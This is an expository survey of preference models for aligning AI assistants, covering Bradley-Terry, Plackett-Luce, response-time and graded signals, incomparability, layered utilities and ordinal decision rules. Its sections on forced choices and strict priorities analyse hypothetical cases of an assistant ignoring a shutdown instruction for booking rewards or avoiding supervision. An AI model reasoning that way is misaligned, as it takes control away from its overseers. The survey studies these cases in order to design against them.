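People can also rank several options at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks a favourite from the whole list, then from what is left, and so on. At each step, an option's chance of being picked is proportional to e^score.

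Suppose three packages have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The values of e^score are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first package has a 7.39 / 11.11, or 67 per cent, chance of ranking first. The second then beats the third 73 per cent of the time. The chance of this exact ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49 per cent. With only two options, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

DPO's shortcut also works for lists, because every answer in a list responds to the same request, so the constant cancels again. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) makes this substitution for SimPO, a method related to DPO.

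### Near-certain preferences

The last rows of the Bradley-Terry table show a weakness of the model, which is that the reward gap becomes very sensitive to the choice rate as that rate nears 100 per cent. The gap grows by more than 5 when the rate rises from 98 to 99.99 per cent, compared with only 0.08 when it rises from 50 to 52 per cent. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows how this sensitivity affects predictions about pairs that nobody compared.

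In their example, people choose A over C 99 per cent of the time and C over B 2 per cent of the time. The data include no comparisons of A with B. Two training runs on the same data might end up 1 per cent above or below the first figure, at 99.99 or 98.01 per cent:

| Learned rate for A over C | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | Predicted rate for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 50% |
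| 99% | 4.6 | 3.9 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 3.9 | 99.5% |

The two runs would look almost identical on the training questions, yet one treats A and B as equally good and the other treats A as the near-certain winner. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit and affects any smooth model of the same general kind. Their formula implies that for about 7 per cent of all combinations of the two known rates, a small change in the first rate changes the prediction by more than twice that amount.

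Xu and Kankanhalli also tested language models trained with DPO. They gave Llama-3-8B artificial comparisons of dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100 per cent, and left out comparisons of the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in this rate swung the trained models' preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some swings happened where the theory didn't predict any, which the researchers suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or training difficulties.

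A developer can weaken near-certain preferences in the data, but this is a poor choice for preferences that should be near-certain, such as never booking a flight on the wrong date. Xu and Kankanhalli also recommend longer ranked lists, because they find that the probability of a complete ranking is less sensitive in the Plackett-Luce model. However, the probability that one option ranks above another still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so predictions about pairs remain as sensitive as before.

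### Near-copies

Longer lists cause a different problem when some options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose a bus or a car, so the two have equal scores. If a second, identical bus is added, it gets the same score, and the Plackett-Luce model assigns each of the three options a probability of one third. But the commuter's taste for cars hasn't changed, so the sensible prediction is still one half for the car, with one quarter for each bus.

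The cause is an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen must stay the same whatever else is on the list. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues trace the classic example of red and blue buses to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to the same difficulty with chatbots, whose answers to a question may often be nearly identical.

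The error can reverse a reward model's ranking. In an experiment in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each question came with one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's style, the reward model gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores. If 70 per cent of people prefer the informative style and divide evenly among its three answers, each of those answers gets about 23 per cent of the choices. The short answer gets 30 per cent, so it looks like the best. The informative answers would score higher only if more than 75 per cent of people preferred their style.

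Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced with the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can still distort the scores when the choices come from people who disagree. The same can happen with one traveller whose mood changes. Suppose the traveller ranks three holidays in one of these orders:

- beach, city, mountains (60 per cent of days);
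- city, mountains, beach (30 per cent);
- mountains, beach, city (10 per cent).

The beach beats the city in 70 per cent of comparisons and the mountains in 60 per cent, and the city beats the mountains in 90 per cent. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these rates exactly. When every pair appears equally often, the penalised fit ranks options by their average win rate, counting each option as winning half the time against itself. The beach averages 60 per cent and the city 57 per cent, so the beach comes first.

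If we add a second mountain holiday that differs from the first only in the name of the hotel, the beach still averages 60 per cent, but the city rises to 65 per cent. The city's average rises because the traveller usually prefers it to the mountains, and that comparison now counts twice. The city now has the highest score, although the traveller's feelings about the beach and the city haven't changed.

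Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that closely resemble others. If the two mountain holidays share the weight of one, the beach comes first again. In an experiment with one prompt, language models wrote the answers and judged them, with and without extra near-copies. Adding the near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one. The method needs a good measure of similarity, since two itineraries with almost the same wording may differ in the one date that matters.

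Cherapanamjeri and colleagues instead change the model so that the values of different options can rise and fall together. On a day when the commuter likes one bus, they will like the other too. But pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. If all the options are equally good on average, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, whether or not their values move together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the same pairwise choice rates always fit infinitely many versions of their model.

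Asking people to pick the best of three solves this. If they choose the car about half the time, the values of the two buses probably move together; if they choose it a third of the time, all three values vary separately. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the whole model, apart from the zero and unit of the value scale. Choices from larger sets are therefore informative, but a designer who fits Plackett-Luce to them will misinterpret them.

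### Adding information about strength

A designer can ask people how strongly they prefer an option, for example as an amount of money, or look for signs of strength in existing data. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses existing data. One sign of strength is response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is clear.

Suppose a traveller takes 1.2 seconds to choose a direct flight over one with a stop, and 2.3 seconds to choose breakfast over a late checkout. ResponseRank ranks the two comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to make the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected options larger for the first comparison than for the second. It uses these differences as the scores in the Plackett-Luce formula. An imaginary item with a score of 0 always comes last, which pushes both differences above zero. The method compares times only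 within groups such as one person's answers, because some people read more slowly than others. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't assume that a choice made twice as fast reflects a preference twice as strong.

On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry method using 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons between language model answers with four human judgements each. Response times didn't help there, perhaps because the judges also had to fill in ratings and explanations. Accuracy on a separate test, RewardBench 2, rose by 0.6 percentage points when judges were asked whether a preference was clear or slight, but this could easily be chance.

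Agreement among the four judges worked much better, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. This signal is closely related to the one the Bradley-Terry model uses, since four people answering the same question are a small set of repetitions. It requires four judgements per comparison, so it is most useful when a developer has already collected them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses graded answers, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers had previously chosen by hand how much each grade should count. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried requiring reward gaps to exceed margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades. The paper instead uses ordinal regression to learn from the data where one grade ends and the next begins.

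Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap between two packages' scores is 2. The chance of each grade is the chance that the gap plus random noise falls in that grade's range. This gives 20 per cent for "slightly better", 35 per cent for "better" and 27 per cent for "significantly better". The remaining 18 per cent is the chance of a tie or a preference for the other package. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

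A penalty is still needed with thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores already put every answer in the right grade, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always improves the fit, so without a penalty both would grow forever.

They compared three versions of their method with three older ones, using three language models, two training sets and two benchmarks. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. It was clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test comparisons, its predictions were within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with at most 48.7 per cent for the older reward models with thresholds fitted afterwards.

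In one test, their version made 282 errors, compared with 433 for the plain Bradley-Terry method, and the average score gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The smaller gap is harder to interpret because scores have no natural unit and a penalty on the thresholds can shrink the whole scale, so part of the fall may come from all scores being smaller.

### Training on ranks alone

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and discards the size of the gaps between scores. It modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method in which the language model writes several answers to each request and a reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. GOPO replaces this result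 with a value based only on the answer's rank, evenly spaced from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst.

Suppose the reward model gives four itineraries these scores:

| Score | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +1.73 | +2.00 |
| 5.1 | −0.52 | +0.67 |
| 5.0 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 4.9 | −0.63 | −2.00 |

GRPO treats the other three itineraries as almost equally bad because the top score is so much higher. If the first itinerary is the best but the reward model scored it too far above the rest, GOPO corrects the distortion. GOPO also gives more weight to the small differences among the other three, which helps only if their order is right.

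Choi and colleagues tested both methods on summaries, chat and instruction-following with three sizes of the Qwen3 language model. On summaries and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best reward on held-out requests in about half as many training steps. GPT-5 was also used to compare answers from the two models after equal amounts of training. GOPO's win rate was at most about 60 per cent, often close to 50 per cent and sometimes lower.

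The faster progress may not come entirely from ignoring magnitudes. Evenly spaced ranks also make the updates larger, which Choi and colleagues link to the faster training. With eight answers per request, as in these experiments, the average squared value in GOPO's column is 1.7 times that in GRPO's.

### When magnitudes are worth keeping

ResponseRank and ordinal regression add information from people, whereas GOPO discards gaps between scores that came from a reward model. Those gaps may reflect the penalty on large scores, the assumed shape of the noise or which comparisons people happened to make. It can therefore make sense both to collect better evidence of how strong people's preferences are and to ignore gaps that have little evidence behind them.

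Knowing how strong preferences are can also improve the ranking. If a traveller strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody asked them to compare the two. A reward model that has learned these strengths will rank new options more accurately, which would help GOPO too.

But if the gaps between a reward model's scores are accurate, discarding them loses useful information. Suppose an assistant writes eight itineraries. Seven are equally good apart from trivial differences, and one misses a connection. GRPO gives the bad itinerary about −2.6 and each good one about +0.4. GOPO gives the bad one −2 but also gives −1.4 to whichever good itinerary happens to rank seventh, so training discourages a plan the traveller would have been happy with.

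## When the person cannot rank two options or refuses a trade-off

A reward model gives each travel package a score, so it always ranks any two packages or ties them. A traveller may be unable to rank two packages or call them equally good. Suppose package A offers a direct flight with a non-refundable ticket, and package B offers a one-stop flight with a refundable ticket. The traveller understands both but finds them incomparable, neither preferring one nor considering them equally good.

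### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish incomparability from a tie by making one option slightly better. Suppose we add free breakfast to package A, and the traveller prefers this new package, A+, to A. If A and B were tied, the traveller would also have to prefer A+ to B, by transitivity. So if they still have no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not tied.

An assistant that records every "no preference" as a tie will make mistakes. For example, if it records that A+ ties with B and B ties with A, it will infer that A+ ties with A and conclude that breakfast is worth nothing. The assistant also shouldn't treat pairs that a CP-net leaves unranked as ties.

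The test can also give a positive result when only one scale of value is involved. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe people who can't detect differences in value below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and A, B and A+ are worth 10, 10.6 and 11.2. The traveller can tell that A+ is better than A, but not whether B is better or worse than either. Larger improvements help to distinguish this case from a conflict between objectives. With a threshold of 1, an improvement of more than 2 always settles an undecided comparison. When objectives conflict, no fixed size of improvement is always enough, and very different packages may stay incomparable after a large one.

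### Whether hard choices reflect only ignorance

Some philosophers think that of any two options, either one is better or they are tied, and that a choice is hard only because the person doesn't know which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this a minority position and disagrees with it, but doesn't argue against it at length. Wang's main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would be hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare.

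A defender of the ignorance view can reply that the student would still not know how much each consideration matters. The small-improvement test doesn't refute this view either, because someone who is very unsure which of two packages is better has little reason to change their mind when one of them also includes breakfast.

The disagreement affects what an assistant should do. If the traveller hesitates because their meeting may be cancelled, the assistant can find out more or wait. If they would hesitate even with all the facts, further research will not help. The assistant should then let the traveller decide, or pick either package if the choice is minor.

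### Why weighted sums and Pareto fronts miss incomparability

Agents with several objectives usually either take a weighted sum of the scores on each objective or find the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang argues that neither method can identify incomparability.

Weighted sums fail for the same reason as a reward model, because they give each option a single number.

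A Pareto front leaves two options unranked when each is better in some respect, whether or not the person can rank them. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither has more of both fruits, so both can be on the front whether a shopper finds them equally good, finds them incomparable, or clearly prefers one. Similarly, a hotel that costs a dollar less than a far better one can stay on the front, although hardly anyone would find the choice difficult.

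Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models, each with a different but reasonable set of weights. If all the models score the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score the two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's conflicting judgements to those of a jury.

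Suppose package A scores 8 for comfort and 2 for flexibility, and package B scores 3 and 7. Adding breakfast to A raises its comfort score to 8.5. Comfort has a weight of 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, with the rest of the weight on flexibility.

| Package | Score with comfort at 0.4 | Score with comfort at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| A with breakfast | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| B | 5.4 | 4.6 |

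The models rank A and B differently, and still do when breakfast is included, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Both models would rank A higher than B if A's comfort score rose above 10.5.

The ensemble handles ties poorly, however. With two objectives and two different sets of weights, both models can score two packages equally only if the packages match on both objectives. A traveller who is indifferent between some extra comfort and some extra flexibility will therefore look as if they find the packages incomparable. Wang finds the same confusion in Pareto fronts.

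Someone also has to decide which weights are reasonable. In the example, A and B tie when comfort's weight is exactly 0.5. If the designer allowed only weights from 0.51 to 0.6, the ensemble would show a clear preference for A. Wang acknowledges that an ensemble would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model, and has not tested one.

Wang's criticism of Pareto fronts also depends on what the front compares. If we treat the two columns of the table as two utilities, one package is unanimously preferred exactly when it is better on both. The ensemble is then a Pareto comparison of packages on overall judgements instead of on comfort and flexibility. So a Pareto method can represent incomparability if it uses the right utilities, though learning those utilities is the harder problem.

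### What forced choices do to the data

In most preference datasets, people have to choose. Wang points out that if someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona, they may have preferred it all along, come to prefer it after some thought, or picked it arbitrarily. The recorded choice is the same in each case.

Benavoli and colleagues work out what a learner will conclude from such choices. They imagine a rational person with two utilities who must choose even when the utilities conflict. The person combines them, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, but w varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

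Suppose the weight w on the first utility roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If one package is better than another by 0.3 on the first utility and 0.2 on the second, the person always chooses it, because no weight between 0 and 1 can reverse the order. If it is instead better by 3 on the first utility and worse by 2.5 on the second, the person chooses it only when w is above 2.5 / 5.5, or about 0.45, which happens 68 per cent of the time.

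The first package's average advantage is 0.25 in both comparisons. But under a model with a single utility, the person's choices appear perfectly consistent in one and frequently mistaken in the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the person appears only partly rational under this assumption, and that their choices appear noisier when the utilities conflict.

Forcing a person to choose between options they cannot compare can make an agent less willing to accept supervision. In one model, a robot can act, do nothing or let the person decide. If the robot is certain about what the person wants but expects them to make mistakes, letting them decide can only make things worse, so it never does. If it is uncertain about what they want, letting them decide may be worthwhile despite the mistakes. Forcing a rational person to choose therefore gives an overconfident robot a reason to avoid supervision.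 Letting the person say that two options are incomparable removes this reason, but only if the person is otherwise fully rational.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* cites a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who could postpone a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir had earlier found that people postpone more decisions when the options conflict more.

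### Letting people answer "incomparable"

The same paper proposes a method that accepts four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that raters couldn't compare, but in this method those pairs help the learner work out where a person's objectives conflict.

The method gives each option a separate utility for every objective. It then calculates how far the first option is ahead of the second on each one. For two objectives, call these differences δ₁ and δ₂. Each answer gets a score:

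first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

Each answer's probability is proportional to e^score, as in the Plackett-Luce model. α and β reflect how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ determines how strongly the person reacts to conflict. With a single objective and only the first two answers, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

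The table shows the results for comfort and flexibility when γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = −0.5.

| Difference in comfort and flexibility | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 89.7% | 0.2% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| (0, 0) | 23.5% | 23.5% | 38.7% | 14.3% |
| (3, −3) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 92.0% |
| (10, 0) | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 82.6% |

The first three rows are sensible, but the last is not. There, the first package is much more comfortable and just as flexible, so the traveller has no reason to hesitate. The model gets this wrong because its score for "incomparable" depends on how unequal the differences in comfort and flexibility are, even when neither difference favours the second package.

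With two objectives, keeping γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71) prevents this. If γ is 0.5, the model gives "first is better" a probability of 87 per cent in the last row. But the probability of "incomparable" for (3, −3) also falls, from 92 to 58 per cent. With three objectives, γ has to be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ meets all the paper's requirements and avoids the error.

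Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish "incomparable" from "equally good" or "not sure". Training them would take conceptual work that is hard to scale, and relying on experts would make the data less representative. A designer could avoid some of this difficulty by asking ordinary questions about A and B, and then about A+ and B. This takes more questions, and the answers could still reflect uncertainty.

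### Why the loss cannot be convex

As with the Bradley-Terry model, the model is trained to reduce the loss, which is −ln of each recorded answer's probability. If the loss is convex, a program that keeps lowering it can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its neighbors but not the lowest overall. The paper proves that with two or more objectives, the loss can't be convex in the utility differences for all four answers if the model meets some basic requirements.

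The most likely answer must be "equally good" when the options do not differ on any objective, "incomparable" when one option is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others, and "better" for an option that is far ahead on every objective.

To see the conflict, consider differences of the form (x, −x), where x runs from a very large negative number to a very large positive one. The proof assumes that all four losses are convex and reaches a contradiction:

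1. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. A convex curve that levels off at a finite value at both ends must be flat. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same everywhere along the line. Call it p.
2. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than "incomparable". The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p is below 1/2.
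3. "Equally good" must have a probability below p at each end. If this probability stayed above zero at either end, convexity would prevent it from being higher in the middle than at that end. But it has to be above p in the middle, so it must fall to zero at both ends.
4. At each end, the two "better" answers must then share the remaining probability of 1 − p. Neither can reach p, so each must have more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their losses are finite at both ends, so their probabilities are also the same everywhere along the line.
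5. The other three probabilities never change, so the probability of "equally good" can't change either. It is zero at the ends and must be zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the most likely answer.

A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a better formula, unless they drop one of the requirements. In practice, training may stop at utilities that are not the best fit. The paper's bound on the resulting error includes a term that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows and is larger when people answer "incomparable" more often. The paper gives a method that finds the best fit for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but it leaves finding an efficient method for three or more as an open question.

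### What the four answers leave unidentified

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* shows that the answers to suitably varied comparisons determine the sum of the differences. But even with unlimited data and perfect training, they don't determine how strongly the person's objectives conflict. For example, a difference of (4, 2) with γ = 1 gives the same probabilities as (5, 1) with γ = 0.5, because the sum is 6 in both cases and the smaller γ exactly offsets the wider gap.

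The learner also can't tell which objective is which, so if it finds two, it doesn't know which one is comfort. With three, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well. For example, a gain of 2 on one objective and a loss of 1 on each of the others produces the same answers as a gain of 1.73 on one, a loss of 1.73 on another and no change on the third.

The designer also has to say how many objectives there are. This is reasonable when the objectives are comfort and flexibility, but harder when the traveller can't list everything they care about.

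An agent can still use the learned objectives, because a policy that maximises their sum also maximises the sum of the true ones. If there are two objectives and the designer sets γ at or above its true value, every policy that is best under some positive weights on the learned objectives is on the true Pareto front. But if the designer sets γ too high, the agent may miss some of the more extreme trade-offs.

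### Strict priorities

A person who refuses to trade one thing for another may still be able to rank all the options. A traveller comparing packages of a flight and a hotel may always want the shorter flight, however far the hotel is from the centre, and consider the hotel only when the flights take equally long. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It is transitive and also complete, which means the traveller can compare any two packages.

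Yet if flight times and hotel distances can take any value within a range, no utility function can represent this ranking. For each flight time, the function would have to give the package with the nearest hotel a higher number than the package with the farthest, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different flight times can't overlap, because even the worst package with a shorter flight ranks above the best package with a longer one.

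Every gap contains at least one fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different fractions, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as flight times. But there are more flight times than fractions, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and the points in a continuous range can't.

The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many possible values. If flights last a whole number of hours and hotels are 0 to 10 whole kilometres from the centre, the assistant can subtract 11 points for each hour and 1 point for each kilometre. One hour then always outweighs the largest possible difference in distance. If flight times are given to the minute, the assistant must subtract 11 points for each minute, or 660 per hour. The number of points per hour keeps growing as the measurements become more precise.

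### The case for layered utilities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that some instructions need this kind of priority. Their main example is the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that stops when told to, doesn't prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise does its job well.

A fixed bonus for obeying doesn't guarantee that an assistant will obey. Suppose it gets 10 points for stopping when told to, and can gain up to 4 points from each booking it finishes. Stopping is worth more when two bookings are left, since they add at most 8 points, but three could add 12, so the assistant may ignore the instruction. A larger bonus only raises the number of bookings at which this happens. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 4 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the assistant could no longer tell good bookings from bad ones.

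Benavoli and colleagues instead keep two separate utilities. The first is 1 if the agent does what it was told about shutting down and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures how well the agent does the task. The agent compares options on the second only when they tie on the first, so no number of bookings can outweigh an instruction to stop.

The first utility has to depend on the instruction, because an agent that always preferred to be shut down would try to cause its own shutdown. Learning this dependence from comparisons is risky. If the data don't record what the person asked for, the agent learns to prefer whichever outcome most of the examples favour. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers build in the top layer and have the agent learn only the lower one.

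The main objection is that the top layer may decide almost everything. Suppose a traveller gives safety strict priority over price and comfort. Two flights will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so the assistant will pay thousands of dollars extra to reduce a tiny risk by a tiny amount. It may never consider comfort. Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a robot must put "do not kill" above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to get a coffee.

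They reply that an instruction to shut down is much clearer. The agent either obeys it or doesn't, so most ordinary options tie on the top layer and the lower layer still matters. A designer could similarly treat all flights below a certain level of risk as equally safe. Price and comfort would then matter again, but the designer has to choose the limit, and the agent would reject a flight just above it in favor of one just below it, whatever the difference in price. Strict priority therefore works best for requirements that an agent can clearly meet or fail.

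### The reasons behind preferences

Incomparability and strict priorities concern the form of a ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader criticism that even an accurate ranking leaves out the reasons and values that produced it. One traveller may prefer direct flights because airports are hard to get around in a wheelchair, and another because direct flights emit less carbon. They may rank flights identically. But if the assistant suggests a night train with two changes, the train may delight the second traveller and be unusable for the first.

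Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from such reasons, so a system needs to understand the reasons to predict what people will want in new situations. Listing features such as "helpful" or "novel" is not enough, because judging whether a plan is helpful requires working out what someone is trying to achieve. They propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, combines the results where they can, and then acts on a ranking that may still have gaps.

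They also think AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. Wang replies that these standards can conflict too. An assistant that should be both frank and tactful may face a hard choice about how to describe a bad hotel.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, and 91 per cent did not specify which group of people's values were meant.

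These figures don't represent all alignment research. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and selected from work published up to 2024 that cited them. Papers that cite well-known work on learning from human feedback are more likely than others to use preferences. Some classifications were also matters of judgement. The readers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their agreement scored only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

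Preferences are still useful for several reasons. Wang notes that data on people's choices are abundant, and that the alternatives tend to be less democratic because they rely more on experts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list comparing every possible course of events would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. They also accept learning rewards from preferences when the task is narrow and people are willing to make trade-offs in it.

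If a traveller regularly pays $80 more for a direct flight, a booking assistant can often choose well among similar flights without knowing why. But it should ask for the reason before suggesting a night train.

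## Choosing between options with uncertain outcomes

Even when a traveller has ranked every package, the assistant may not know which one a booking will deliver. A standby seat may not come free, or a hotel may overbook. The assistant then has to compare lotteries over packages, and a ranking of packages doesn't determine a ranking of lotteries.

As in the earlier standby example, the middle package beats an even chance of the best or the worst when the utilities are 10, 6 and 0, but loses when they are 10, 2 and 0. The better choice can also change without any change in the ranking when both options are risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5.

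Repeated decisions have the same problem. An example in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) can be adapted to an assistant that books one trip after another. It can book the middle package every time, or it can book the best one whenever the traveller has loyalty points, with a 50 per cent chance each time of using them up. If the points run out, the next trip has to be the worst package, after which the points are restored. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, booking the best package is worth 3.2 and booking the middle one is worth 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, which rank the packages in the same order, the values are 16 and 18, so the assistant should book the middle package instead.

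If the agent receives one of only two possible rewards at every step, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect which policy is best. The best policy is the one that earns the higher reward most often, with later rewards discounted.

### Picking the option more likely to turn out better

An assistant could try to avoid utilities by picking whichever option is more likely to give the better result. This rule requires only a ranking of results and the probability of each situation. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, test it on three options, f, g and h, in six possible situations. Higher numbers are better, and the rule uses only their order within each row.

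| Situation | Probability | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| 4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Option f does better than g in situations 1, 2 and 4, g does better than h in situations 1, 3 and 6, and h does better than f in situations 4, 5 and 6. Each of these sets of situations has a total probability of 5/9, so the rule produces a cycle, and an assistant that followed it could become a money pump.

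The rule also ignores how much better each result is. If the numbers were dollars, f would gain $8.89 on average and h would lose $1.11, yet the rule picks h over f.

Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give a smaller example with three equally likely situations. Here it is with travel packages:

| Booking | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
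|---|---|---|---|
| F | Best | Middle | Worst |
| G | Middle | Worst | Best |
| H | Worst | Best | Middle |

F beats G in two of the three situations, G beats H in two, and H beats F in two. But all three bookings are the same lottery, with a one-third chance of each package, so a traveller who cares only about the package has no reason to prefer one booking to another.

### Ranking situations by plausibility

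Dubois, Fargier and Prade replace the probabilities with a possibility ordering, which ranks situations from most to least plausible. A group of situations is only as plausible as its most plausible member, so a group of implausible situations is implausible however many it contains. Option f is better than g if some situation in which f does better is more plausible than every situation in which g does better.

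This rule can't produce a cycle of strict preferences, because if f is better than g and g is better than h, then f is better than h. In the most plausible situations where the three results are not all equally good, f does at least as well as g, and g at least as well as h, since otherwise one of the two preferences would fail. In each of these situations at least one of the differences is strict, so f does better than h.

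But the rule compares options only in the most plausible situations where they differ. Dubois, Fargier and Prade illustrate this with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook making a five-egg omelette has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the omelette, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. If the egg is more plausibly fresh, the best action under the rule is to break it into the omelette, which risks ruining the whole meal. If it is more plausibly rotten, the best action is to throw it away. If the two are equally plausible, the rule ranks none of the three actions above another. The cup, which is the cautious choice, is never ranked above both alternatives.

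An assistant using this rule would book a tight connection whenever catching it was more plausible than missing it, even if missing it meant a night at the airport. A designer can make the assistant less reckless by leaving some situations unranked, but the rule then leaves many options unranked too.

Fargier and Perny show that a different way of ranking situations would not help. They consider rules that compare two options only by which one does better in each situation. Suppose such a rule has transitive strict preferences, outcomes keep the same order in every situation, and there are at least three levels of outcome. Then a single group of situations determines the result. An option that does better in every situation in the group wins, regardless of how it does in the others. If each option does better in some of the group's situations, neither wins.

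The rule leaves many options unranked when the group is large and can lead to reckless choices when it is small. If the ranking of options must also be complete and its ties transitive, the group shrinks to a single situation, which the rule must treat as more plausible than all the others combined. The rule then cannot be used for a traveller who thinks that two situations are equally likely. A later paper, *Qualitative decision theory*, compares these limits with similar difficulties in voting theory.

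### Putting plausibility and preference on one scale

A designer can get more cautious advice by grading plausibility and preference on the same scale. Under one pessimistic rule, an option gets two grades in each situation, one for how good its result is and one for how implausible the situation is. The higher grade becomes the option's score for that situation, and the lowest of these scores is its overall score. A bad result therefore lowers the overall score only if the situation is plausible enough. When the cook has little idea whether the egg is fresh, the best option under this rule is the cup.

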